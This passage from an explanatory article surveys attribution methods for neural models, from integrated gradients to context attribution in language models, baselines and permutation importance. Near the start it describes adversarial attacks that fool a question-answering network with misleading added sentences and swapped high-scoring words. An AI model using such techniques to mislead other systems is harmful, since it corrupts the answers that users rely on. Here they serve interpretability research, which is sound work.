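If a word had a low score, by contrast, changing it was not expected to change the answer. For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the image system correctly answered "very", and most of the words had scores near zero. The system gave the same answer when the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "asymmetrical" or "spherical", and even when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

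They repeated this on a larger scale by replacing the subject of each question with nouns that consistently received low scores, producing questions such as "What is the tweet doing?" The system kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, a high rate given that the questions no longer made sense. The result would be more informative about the scores if there were a matching figure for replacing high-scoring words.

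Together, these tests support using the scores to find words that strongly or weakly affect a system's answers. They don't confirm the exact numbers, such as the 0.98 for "gold", because none of the tests compared the size of a word's score with the size of the change it caused. They also don't show that integrated gradients is needed to find the influential words. Many of the top words, such as "what", "how" and "many", are also among the most common words in questions, so someone with a list of those might have written equally damaging phrases. The researchers chose integrated gradients because it is easy to run and satisfies certain axioms, and they did not test the alternatives.

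### Predicting which misleading sentences work

For passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to predict the outcome of an attack devised by Jia and Liang. They analysed a network by Yu and colleagues that answers a question by picking out a span of text from a paragraph, and tested it with the attack's misleading sentences. Each sentence resembles an answer to the question, but some of its words are replaced so that the correct answer stays the same.

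In one attack, the question was "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?" and the added sentence was "According to net state product, Adelaide ranks 7 in New Zealand". The network still answered correctly. The word "Australia" had a high score in the question but was missing from the added sentence. Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore expected attacks to fail more often when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring word.

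They checked this on 1,000 pairs of a question and an added sentence. The network had answered every question correctly before the sentence was added. The attack succeeded in 508 cases. When the sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. These figures imply that about 400 sentences lacked such a word and about 600 had one, so the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

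The scores came from the original paragraph, which the attack changes, so the result is some evidence that word scores can remain informative when the context changes a little. Another possible explanation for the difference is that a sentence lacking an important noun from the question probably resembles the question less overall, which alone could make it less misleading. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often attacks fail when the sentence lacks a low-scoring noun instead.

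Mudrakarta and colleagues also took five attacks that had failed and put high-scoring words back into the sentences. All five then fooled the network. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", for example, "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" failed, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" worked. This is more direct evidence than the 1,000 cases, although five chosen examples can't show how often the change works. In three of the five, they also moved the sentence to the beginning of the paragraph, so the new position may have contributed.

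## How is it applied to language models given documents, tables or images?

The 2018 study measured the probability of a single choice, such as an operation or an answer. A language model instead writes a response of many tokens (words or pieces of words), one at a time. Its prompt often contains a question and several documents, and people usually want to know which documents the response depended on. Researchers call this task context attribution. The "context" is the documents, which are the target group, while the question keeps its actual value.

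The calculation starts from a response that the model has already written with the full prompt. Researchers remove a segment of the documents, such as a sentence, and run the model on the shorter prompt followed by the original response. The model writes nothing new in this run. It only assigns a probability to each token of the existing response. With q for the question, C for the documents and y₁, y₂ and so on for the response tokens, the measured output is

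log p(y | q, C) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | q, C, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

A segment's effect is the fall in this sum when the segment is missing. The logarithm is useful because the probability of a whole response is a product of many numbers below 1, so it is usually tiny. A fall of 0.69 in the log-probability means the response became half as likely, whatever its original probability. In the running example, blanking the table lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.15, so its log-probability falls by 1.79.

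### Scoring the segments of a document

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, a widely used method, in 2024. As Trinh and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows.

1. Divide the documents into segments.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each segment with probability 1/2.
3. Run the model on the question, the kept segments and the original response, and record the response's log-probability.
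4. Repeat this for M masks.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-probability from which segments were present. The weight of each segment is its score.

The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

Σⱼ (log pⱼ − Σᵢ βᵢmᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

where pⱼ is the response's probability under mask j, mᵢⱼ is 1 if that mask keeps segment i and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is the segment's weight. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if a response depends on only a few sentences in a long document.

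ContextCite resembles LIME, but it gives no extra weight to prompts that are nearly complete. Every run keeps the question and removes a random set of segments, so each score is a segment's average effect when about half of the others are missing. This matters when a response needs several segments together. Suppose four sentences raise the log-probability by 2, but only if all four are present. Removing any one of them from the full prompt lowers it by the full 2. In the random prompts, the other three are all present only one time in eight, so a linear fit without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of 0.25. The penalty could reduce these weights to zero.

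Leave-one-out attribution applies the single-word deletion of the earlier section to segments, removing one at a time while keeping the others in place. It takes k + 1 runs for k segments, which requires a lot of computation for long documents, so several methods approximate it. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reuses stored computations from earlier runs, scores large blocks before their parts, and replaces the original model with one that needs less computation. The replacement model's results need some care because it may depend on different segments than the original.

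TracLLM (Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important segments instead of scoring them all. It splits the documents in half, scores both halves, splits the best-scoring blocks again, and continues until each remaining block is a single segment. Each block gets two scores, the fall in log-probability when it is removed from the full prompt and the rise when it is the only document text present. The final score is either twice the first or the second, whichever is larger. If the search keeps three blocks at each level, 1,024 segments take about 110 runs instead of 1,025. The search may discard a block early because its one important sentence had no visible effect at that stage.

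None of these shortcuts guarantees accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee under an assumption about the model. It replaces deletion with a number for each token, from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where it is gone. Raising the number gradually suppresses attention from other tokens to that token. Attention is the mechanism that carries information between tokens. The effect of raising the number all the way to 1 can be written as a Taylor series around the full prompt, with one term for the gradient and further terms for how the gradient changes.

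A single pass gives the gradient for every token, but the gradient can be zero even for a token that matters. To estimate the remaining terms, the algorithm turns all the dials at once in a random direction and calculates how the gradients change. Each calculation gives a rough estimate for every token, and averaging over many random directions improves the estimates. The algorithm then deletes the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates, one at a time, and measures the effect of each deletion exactly.

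For an error proportional to ε, the method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs, regardless of the prompt's length. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215 runs, compared with 100,000 for exact deletion in a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the theorem does not specify a constant factor and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

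Their assumption, called stability, is that the later terms of the series shrink quickly, which limits the size of effects that only many tokens together can produce. Whether it holds depends on how the dials gradually delete a token, and there is no agreed way to do that. Liaw and colleagues found a decay consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and tested the method on a small retrieval task. Even where the guarantee holds, an error of 0.01 is too large to measure a token's effect of 0.001, and effects that small may be common in long prompts. The method also works for groups of tokens, whose effects may be large enough to measure.

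| Method | Runs of the model for k segments | What the score measures or approximates |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | One for each random mask | Average effect with about half of the other segments missing |
| Exact leave-one-out | k + 1 | Effect with all other segments present |
| AttriBoT | Fewer or cheaper runs than exact leave-one-out | Effect with all other segments present |
| TracLLM | Grows with the logarithm of k | Larger of the segment's effect alone and twice its leave-one-out effect |
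| Sketching | Depends on the permitted error, except in short prompts | Effect with all other segments present |

### What does fixing the response assume?

Fixing the response makes the runs comparable because the same text is scored in each. But the scores then depend on the exact wording. If removing a document makes the model write "Norway came first" instead of "The winner was Norway", the original response becomes less likely even though the answer is the same.

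Trinh and colleagues therefore checked whether the model still answered correctly. With Qwen3-32B, keeping only the three segments that TracLLM ranked highest, out of six, preserved the entire gain in accuracy from the documents. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the model could often answer correctly from the other three.

Holding the response fixed can also hide a document's influence on later tokens. Suppose a model given a medal table writes "Norway won the most gold medals, so the answer is Norway." Without the table, the probability of the first "Norway" might fall from 0.90 to 0.15, but the second would remain almost certain because the model can copy the first. Scoring only the final answer, which people usually want explained, would therefore suggest that the table hardly mattered, while scoring the whole response would capture its influence on the first "Norway".

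Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the earlier parts of the response. Their method, CAGE, scores how much each generated sentence depends on every sentence before it in the prompt or the response. Any attribution method can supply these scores. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence's scores add up to 1. It calculates a prompt sentence's total influence on the answer by multiplying the scores along each path between them and adding the products.

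For example, suppose the final sentence gets 0.8 of its score from an earlier generated sentence, 0.2 from the question and nothing directly from the table. The earlier sentence gets 0.75 of its score from the table and 0.25 from the question. The table's total influence is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the question's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scoring on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, using scores from five attribution methods. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematical word problems and checked whether each necessary sentence received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The test is weak because, in their example, irrelevant sentences alternate with necessary ones, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would get full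 marks.

In a second test, which gives better evidence, Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. The output's probability fell faster when they used CAGE's order in all 80 comparisons they report in the main text, by 11% on average for two of the datasets and 16% for the mathematical problems.

The rescaling sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sign that a passage counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the results worse. They describe the graph as an abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. The rescaling also makes the scores add up to 1, which assigns all the credit to text in the prompt, even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

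### Images and video

Comparing an image with text is also difficult because a method's scores for the two may not be on the same scale. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model that correctly counted two dogs in a picture. Two existing attribution methods ranked option letters and punctuation highly but placed no part of the image among the ten most important inputs.

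Part of the problem was that some influence passed through the model's written reasoning. In another picture, an officer's cap supported the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the response raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths, as Yuan and colleagues' proposed method VTRACE does, raised it to 2nd.

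VTRACE then measures the image and the text as whole groups. It keeps the response fixed and replaces the image, the prompt text, or both with padding. Let D be the fall in the response's log-probability in each case. The fall for the text alone, D_text, is the fixed-context effect of the text, because the image stays in place. To divide the joint effect, VTRACE calculates a Shapley value for each group, which with two groups is an average over only two orders:

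φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

φ_text = ½ (D_text + D_both − D_image)

We can apply this to the running example, with the table in place of the image. The log-probability falls by 1.79 without the table, 0.81 without the question and 2.20 without either. The table's Shapley value is therefore 1.59 and the question's is 0.61, which gives the table 72% of the total. Using probabilities instead of their logarithms gives the table 66%. The percentage attributed to an image therefore depends on the scale as well as the baseline.

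The last step multiplies all image scores by one number, so that the totals for image and text match their Shapley values. This keeps the image patches in the same order and changes only how they rank against words. It assumes that both Shapley values are positive, which can be false if an image makes the response less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of visual reasoning questions by removing inputs in order of importance and measuring how likely the original response remained. With image and text ranked together, the average likelihood over the course of the removal was 18% lower for VTRACE than for the best competing method, which means it ranked influential inputs higher. Most of the benefit came from tracing influence indirectly through the response. Without these indirect paths, the average rose from 0.187 to 0.273, while without the Shapley rescaling it rose to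 0.200.

Some inputs divide into more than two groups. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) divided multiple-choice questions about videos into three groups: the video, the question and the answer options. For six models, they estimated Shapley values for every video frame and every word, using 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. To remove an input, they blacked out the frame or replaced the word with a space. They measured the model's raw score for the correct option, even when the model had chosen another.

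They then added up the absolute values of the scores in each group. For LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the answer options made up 70% of the total, and the video and the question 15% each. For VideoLLaMA3, which processed up to 180 frames, the video's share was 30%, but a single frame still counted for much less than a single word. Pollard and Wray conclude that most of these models underuse video.

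The shares poorly predict what happens when a whole group is removed. Video and question had equal shares for LLaVA-Video, but removing the video lowered accuracy from 72% to 46%, while removing the question raised it to 76%. With 50 questions, a rise of four points is only two more correct answers, so the question probably made little difference. One reason for the mismatch is that the shares are based on absolute values, so a word that favours the correct option and another that counts against it both add to their group's share, even though their effects may cancel. Errors in estimating the Shapley values also add to the shares, and these can accumulate over the many frames of a long video.

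The small effect of removing the question makes sense for a multiple-choice test. If only one of five options describes something that happens in the video, a model can find it by comparing the options with the video. Pollard and Wray tested this by adding wrong options taken from other questions. As they added options, the average contribution of a word in the options fell, while the contributions of frames and question words rose.

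The effect on accuracy was less consistent. With ten extra options, removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points, up from 26. On LVBench, which uses videos of about an hour, the drop caused by removing the video shrank from 20 points to 15, while the drop caused by removing the question grew from 8 to 18. A group's measured influence can therefore change with the design of the test, even for the same model.

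### Cells that influenced an answer and cells that support it

Much less work of this kind has been done on tables. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (Borisova, Barth and colleagues, 2025) compared two language models, Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3, by scoring each input as its value multiplied by its gradient at the actual prompt. One example question was about the change in an amount between two years. Mistral-Nemo answered correctly, and its scores were high for the relevant year columns. Llama-3 answered incorrectly, and its highest scores were for the beginning and end of the prompt and for the row named in the question.

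The models also divide numbers differently. Mistral-Nemo processes each digit separately, whereas Llama-3 often takes three digits at once, which separates the last digit of a year from the rest. Borisova and colleagues suspect this made it harder for Llama-3 to tell neighbouring years apart.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The comparison covers only six examples, one model is four times the size of the other, and the scores are for different responses. The gradients come only from the full prompt, so they can miss inputs whose effect has levelled off, as Borisova and colleagues mention. Changing the year columns while keeping the question fixed would show whether Mistral-Nemo's answer depended on them.

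Other work on tables looks for the cells that justify an answer. *TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which renewable energy source is most efficient among those below a certain cost and above a certain level of scalability. The answer is wind power, with an efficiency of 30–45%. The supporting cells include the costs and scalability ratings, although the answer mentions neither.

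TraceBack finds such cells with a series of prompts to a language model. It selects the relevant columns, filters the rows, breaks the question into smaller ones, finds the cells that answer each of these, and links the cells to phrases in the answer. Its only inputs are the table, the question and the finished answer, so it cannot distinguish between two systems that give the same answer for different reasons.

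Evidence that supports an answer may not have influenced the model. Neural Programmer took its answer to the gold-medals question from the first row, and the program never compared the numbers in the gold-medal column. A tool that looks for support would still point to that column. Trinh and colleagues call attribution "contributive" if it measures influence on the model and "corroborative" if it finds supporting evidence.

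Anvekar and colleagues compared TraceBack with a method based on gradients and attention, using cells that people had marked as supporting the answer. On Wikipedia tables from the ToTTo dataset, 74% of the cells TraceBack selected were marked, compared with 43% for the other method. On tables from airline financial reports, the figures were 52% and 19%. TraceBack was therefore better at finding support, but the gradient scores could still be right about influence, since a model may use cells that no person would cite. Testing this would require changing the cells and running the model again.

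### Knowledge stored in the model

A language model can also answer from what it learned in training. This knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the usual baselines cannot remove it, even when they remove every document. In the notation for tables, F(q, t₀) therefore measures what the model can do with the question and its stored knowledge together.

Trinh and colleagues studied this by training models on some of the source texts. They assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages in random order. Three passages came from a collection of texts on which they then trained the model further, and three from a collection they left out of this training. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, before and after the extra training. TokenShapley compares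 the model's internal representations of the response and the documents, while the other methods measure changes in the response's probability.

The training added knowledge. When given no documents, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before training and 76.6% after. Qwen3 8B improved from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The low agreement between passage rankings before and after training, mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B, also appeared in the other models. Across all methods and models, agreement was 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that weights the top passages most and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the weakest results were close to chance. The scores from the three methods that measure changes in probability also shrank after training, as one would expect if the model relied less on the passages.

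Trinh and colleagues regard the low agreement as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. But a measure of influence should change somewhat, since the passage has become redundant for the model. Comparing the results with those from a model trained on unrelated texts would help show how much of the change came from the facts and how much from further training in general.

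If the scores changed only because of what the model had learned, they might show which passages it already knew. Trinh and colleagues tested this by turning the scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as a source the model used from the prompt if it received more than an equal share of the credit, and as already known if it received less. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also considered how well the model could reproduce the response without documents. TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B had the highest accuracy, with 52% of labels correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

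That result shows that these scores can't be used to sort passages by source, but the test was hard. It included only questions that the model got wrong before training and could answer without documents afterward, so the model may have needed none of the six passages. The correct labels also recorded whether a passage had been in the training texts, which doesn't establish what the model relied on for a particular response.

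As with the empty question, reports should include the output without the target group, which here is the probability of the response with no documents. If the documents raise that probability only from 0.85 to 0.90, a low score is little evidence of whether a passage supports the answer. If they raise it from 0.05 to 0.90, a passage with a low score is either irrelevant or repeats information in another passage.

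## What should replace the words that are removed?

The measured influence of a question depends on what the researcher replaces it with. In the running example, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the actual question and 0.40 with an empty one. Suppose the original answer gets a probability of 0.20 when the replacement is a question written for some other table, and 0.70 when it is a different question that people might well ask about this table. The table itself stays the same in every case.

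| Replacement | Probability of the original answer | Influence of the actual question |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Random question from another example | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Question typical of this table | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The 0.50 is how much the words raised the probability compared with no question at all. The 0.70 is how much they raised it compared with a random question about a different table. A random question might ask for a film's director and steer the model away from the right country, which would explain why the probability falls below the 0.40 of the blank. So the extra 0.20 comes from the misleading replacement.

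The influence of 0.20 comes from comparing the actual question with one such as "which nation won the most medals?" That question raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.70 because it also asks for a leading nation, and the actual question adds the last 0.20 by specifying gold. A low influence doesn't mean the model ignored the question, because a model that uses every word should still give the same answer to both questions if the same country is right for both.

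Averaging over many replacement questions also makes the result depend less on luck than using only one. In the earlier comparison, plausible questions averaged 0.60, but a single question could easily give 0.70. The spread is worth reporting too, because an average of 0.60 can come from questions that all give about 0.60 or from some that give 0.95 and others that give 0.10.

### Blanks, neutral phrases and real questions

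Sundararajan and colleagues justify the usual choice for text, zero embeddings, by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the least important word possible. They found that zeros work well even though a text made of them, unlike a black image, isn't a valid input. Padding is a little closer to a network's training data, since short questions contain it, but that data may not include a question made entirely of padding.

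A phrase that seems neutral, such as "please answer", avoids giving the model a strange input but may still affect its output. In the 2018 study, even the low-scoring control phrases made the image system less accurate. Anyone who uses such a phrase should therefore try several and check whether the results agree.

Real questions are familiar text, but they also have their own content, which causes a problem for integrated gradients because the method compares the two questions position by position. Suppose the actual question is "which nation earned the most gold medals" and the baseline is the same question with "silver" instead of "gold". Six of the seven words are identical in both, so they score zero, and "gold" gets the whole difference in the model's output. This explains why the model chose the gold winner over the silver winner, but it doesn't show that "most" was unimportant. If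 the baseline question has a different structure, the method compares words that merely occupy the same position, such as "nation" and "year".

Averaging the word scores over many baseline questions reduces this dependence on one wording. The averaged scores add up to 0.90 minus the average probability under those baseline questions.

### What if the model already has an answer without the question?

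Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives a near-zero output, so that a reader can ignore the baseline. An empty question beside a real table often doesn't give one, because the model may be able to make a fairly confident guess from the table alone.

One could look for a question that does bring the output close to zero. "Which nation finished last?" might give the gold-medal winner a probability of only 0.01, and the scores would then add up to 0.89. But the scores would partly reflect the word "last", which isn't in the actual question. Sundararajan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with images. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but the attributions may then reflect peculiarities of that picture. The researchers therefore want the baseline to contain no signal, as well as to give an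 output near zero. A black image can meet both requirements, but the two can conflict when the table stays in place. The absence of signal seems more important, since a baseline full of other content defeats the purpose of removing the words.

Cui and Fan (2026) go further in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* and call the near-zero rule incorrect. They studied DETR, a network that returns a bounding box and a class score for each object it finds in an image. DETR produces boxes and class scores even for a completely black image, so we can't expect a blank input to give a blank output. Cui and Fan think the rule seemed to work because researchers mostly applied integrated gradients to image classifiers. The last step of such a classifier makes the most likely classes dominate and compresses the other probabilities, so scores near zero are easy to find.

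Their own rule is to choose the baseline from the input alone and accept whatever output the model gives for it. The scores then account for the difference between that output and the output for the original input. Any input can serve as the baseline, depending on what the user wants to compare, although Cui and Fan prefer a black image when explaining a single picture.

This fits fixed-context attribution well, since the output of 0.40 is useful information about what the model does with the table. "Incorrect" seems too strong for the older rule, though, because completeness holds whatever the baseline output is, and a near-zero output only makes the scores easier to read.

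In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) define a neutral input as one on the model's decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5, rather than one whose output is near zero. They also say the baseline should lie among realistic inputs and be the boundary point closest to the input under study.

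To find points on the boundary, Morasso and colleagues use an algorithm that starts from an example and moves it toward a randomly chosen member of the less likely class. The algorithm repeats this, with smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5, until the two classes are equally likely. Morasso and colleagues want the closest point because the line from a distant baseline may cross the boundary more than once, and the average gradient then mixes the effects of several crossings.

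They tested this on four artificial two-class datasets, the largest of which had simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels. In their examples, a close baseline gave only positive scores, while a distant one gave both positive and negative scores. That is weak evidence that the close baseline is more accurate, because negative scores can be informative. For example, the negative score for "most" in the gold-medals question reflected a real change in the program.

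For a table question, the closest point on the boundary would be a slight rewording that makes another country equally likely. This could help explain why the model chose one country over the other, but it wouldn't measure everything the question contributed. Words also can't be changed gradually, so there may be no real question that makes the two countries equally likely.

Leaving out cases in which the empty question already leads to the original answer changes the sample in a study of question words. Suppose the question adds 0.05 on average in 40 cases where the answer stays the same, and 0.60 on average in 60 cases where it changes. The average effect is 0.38 over all 100 cases but 0.60 over the ones that remain. The second figure can't show how much the system relies on questions in general, because the researcher kept only the cases in which it relied on them.

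The filter can also discard large effects. If 0.40 is enough to rank the answer first when the question is blank, the filter would remove the running example, even though the question added 0.50. For the image system in the 2018 study, which often didn't need the question, such a filter could remove more than two-fifths of the correctly answered questions. A study that leaves out these cases should at least report how many there were and the average with them included.

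### Inputs the model has never seen

Replacing a question with a random one produces combinations that are absent from the model's training data, such as a question about a film's director paired with a medal table. Permutation importance, a common way to measure how much a model relies on an input, has the same problem. It shuffles that input's values among the examples in a dataset and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling questions among tables applies the random-question replacement to a whole dataset, but it measures the model's errors against the correct answers, not the probability of the model's own answer.

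*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that shuffling an input's values across examples can be highly misleading when inputs depend on each other. If a medical model receives a patient's sex and whether they are pregnant, shuffling the second input makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data doesn't determine what the model should predict for pregnant men, so the result depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

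Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on ten inputs with known weights. They trained neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 cases. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. With linear models, the ranking was correct in both cases, so correlation distorted it only when the model was flexible.

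A smaller simulation shows how this happens. Only the first of two inputs affected the outcome, but the two were strongly correlated. Among the training cases, the forest's predictions correctly depended almost entirely on the first input. Hardly any cases combined a high first value with a low second value, so the forest's predictions for those combinations averaged over training cases that could be far away, and they depended on both inputs. Shuffling moves many cases into that region, which makes the second input appear important. Neural networks' predictions in that region varied greatly from one trained network to another.

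The forest does respond to the second input there, and this is the basis of a reply to Hooker and Mentch. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) accept that breaking the links between inputs forces a model to extrapolate, but they point out that it also reveals more about the model's mechanism, which they consider highly desirable for purposes such as safety. Someone who wants to know how a table system reacts when a question about a film is paired with a medal table should test that pairing.

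So the objection depends on how people use the result. A large effect from random questions is a fact about the model, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on question words when people ask sensible questions.

Hooker and Mentch recommend replacing an input with values that are plausible given the others, or removing it and training a new model. Retraining avoids implausible combinations of inputs, but it doesn't measure how much the original model relied on the removed input, because the new model can learn to rely on others instead. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. Other inputs, perhaps the season, could presumably take its place, so the original forest may still have used temperature heavily.

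Plausible replacements can also make influence hard to interpret. Suppose a question's measured influence falls from 0.70 to 0.20 when its replacement is a realistic question instead of an unrealistic one. The first score may have been inflated because the input was unfamiliar to the model, or the second may be lower because the realistic question contains much of the same information as the actual one.

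### Information the question shares with the table

Unlike permutation importance, conditional importance preserves the links between inputs. It samples replacements that are plausible given all the other inputs, so the question's measured importance reflects only information that can't be inferred from the table.

König and colleagues introduced Relative Feature Importance to allow anything between these two extremes. The researcher chooses a set of variables, G, and draws replacements that are plausible given G but otherwise unrelated to the example. The importance of the input is

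RFI = error with the replacement − original error.

If G is empty, this is permutation importance. If G contains all the other inputs, it is conditional importance.

For a question about a sports table, if G contains only the table's topic, the replacement questions come from other sports tables, so they fit the subject but may refer to columns that this table lacks. If G also contains the column names, the replacements refer to the right columns, and if G contains the whole table, they are questions about this table. G can also include variables that the model never received, such as the category of the Wikipedia article that the table came from.

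König and colleagues prove that if adding variables to G changes the importance of an input, the input must be related to those variables even after accounting for the rest of G. For example, if the question's importance falls once G includes the column names as well as the topic, the column names contain information about the question that the topic doesn't. This can help a researcher find which part of the context shares information with the question.

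A non-zero importance implies that the model uses the input, because replacing an input that the model ignores can't change its errors. But the input may still provide no information about the correct answer beyond what G provides, because the replacement may have raised the error by creating an unusual combination with the inputs outside G. One can rule this out only when G includes all the other inputs.

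Plausible questions are hard to find in practice. Even WikiTableQuestions has too few per table for a reliable average, and many tables have no recorded questions. A researcher could ask people or a language model to write more, but the measured influence would then depend on how closely the new questions resemble the ones users ask.

### Do permutation and conditional importance agree in theory?

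The two measures can give very different numbers, but *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) argues that under ideal conditions they should agree on which inputs have no importance. It proposes, as a minimal requirement for any measure, that an input should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. This is the condition tested by conditional importance.

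Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about random noise, the best possible predictor's output depends on an input only if that input carries information the others lack. Shuffling a superfluous input therefore leaves this predictor's output unchanged, so the input's permutation importance is zero even though shuffling ignores the links between inputs. In theory, then, permutation importance identifies the same inputs as conditional importance.

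The two measures agree on which inputs score zero, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that they can rank the other inputs differently. The researchers also don't think one treatment of shared information is right for every purpose. For example, a house's number of rooms and its floor area provide overlapping information about its price. Someone interested in what each contributes alone should discount both, but someone who only wants good predictions may find both useful.

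The theory also assumes that the trained model behaves like the ideal one, including on shuffled inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out superfluous inputs, and their experiments on several types of model support this. The forest in Hooker and Mentch's smaller simulation is a counterexample, because it gave importance to an input with no effect on the outcome. A question-answering network trained on a few thousand tables may also be far from ideal.

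Another assumption is that no input is an exact function of the others. Without it, more than one predictor may be ideal. If two inputs are always equal, a model can use the first, the second or their average and make the same predictions on all real data, but shuffling would give the inputs different importance in each model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest removing repeated inputs beforehand or choosing one to represent the group.

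### Why two copies can both score zero

Exact copies are common in language model prompts. An instruction may appear at both the beginning and the end, or two retrieved documents may contain the same sentence. If a prompt states the gold-medals question twice, removing either copy alone changes nothing, as with the redundant words in the film review. Each copy therefore scores zero, although the two together still contribute 0.50.

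Drawing a plausible replacement doesn't help. If we know the second copy is identical to the first, the only plausible text for the first copy is the original text, so the replacement changes nothing and the measured effect is again zero.

RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation) makes the problem easy to see. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, designed it to stop repeated text in a prompt from collecting extra credit. They divide the prompt into units, such as instructions, passages and the question, and calculate for each unit

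Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the unit, C₋ᵢ is the rest of the prompt and T is the model's output. The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the unit reduces our uncertainty about the output when we already know the rest. The RISE score is Δᵢ divided by the sum of these values over all units.

RISE compares the output given the actual unit with the output expected when only the rest of the prompt is known. The calculation needs a collection of prompts, because a single fixed prompt leaves no uncertainty to reduce. The comparison is close to replacing a question with others that are typical of the same table, so choosing the prompts still means choosing a baseline.

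For example, suppose that half of the prompts ask who won the most gold medals and half ask who won the most silver, and that the model's answer always reveals which. The question then carries one bit of information about the answer, the amount needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If the question appears twice, each copy adds zero bits once we know the other. Scoring the copies as a group solves the problem:

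I(both copies; T | rest) = I(first copy; T | rest) + I(second copy; T | first copy, rest) = 1 + 0 = 1.

The group gets one bit, and the repetition doesn't change that. The order of the copies doesn't matter because whichever comes first supplies the bit.

Without grouping, repetition can also distort the scores of other units. If the question and a passage each contribute one bit, each has a RISE score of 50%. If the question appears twice, both copies score zero and the passage scores 100%, even though the model may give the same answers.

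This contradicts some of what Sengupta and colleagues say about their method. They give the example of a person who turns left after one passer-by recommends it and another repeats the advice, and they expect RISE to credit the first passer-by. But they also prove that their formula gives both a score of zero when the advice is identical. They claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, which can't be true when the new text is an exact copy of one of those units.

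Their experiments don't show a clear advantage either. In a test on 30 prompts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, RISE and removing one unit at a time scored the same on both reported measures. In another example, removing units one at a time gave the question 92% of the credit, while a simplified version of RISE gave it almost none and divided the credit among the system instruction and the passages.

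Sengupta and colleagues consider the 92% a fault because, they argue, any prompt without a question disrupts the output. Such disruption may account for part of the figure, as with other unfamiliar inputs. But a prompt without the question doesn't specify what to answer, so we would also expect the question to have a large share if it mattered.

Removing copies as a group works with any of these replacements. Hooker and Mentch give similar advice for correlated inputs. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain, because their individual scores don't determine their joint importance.

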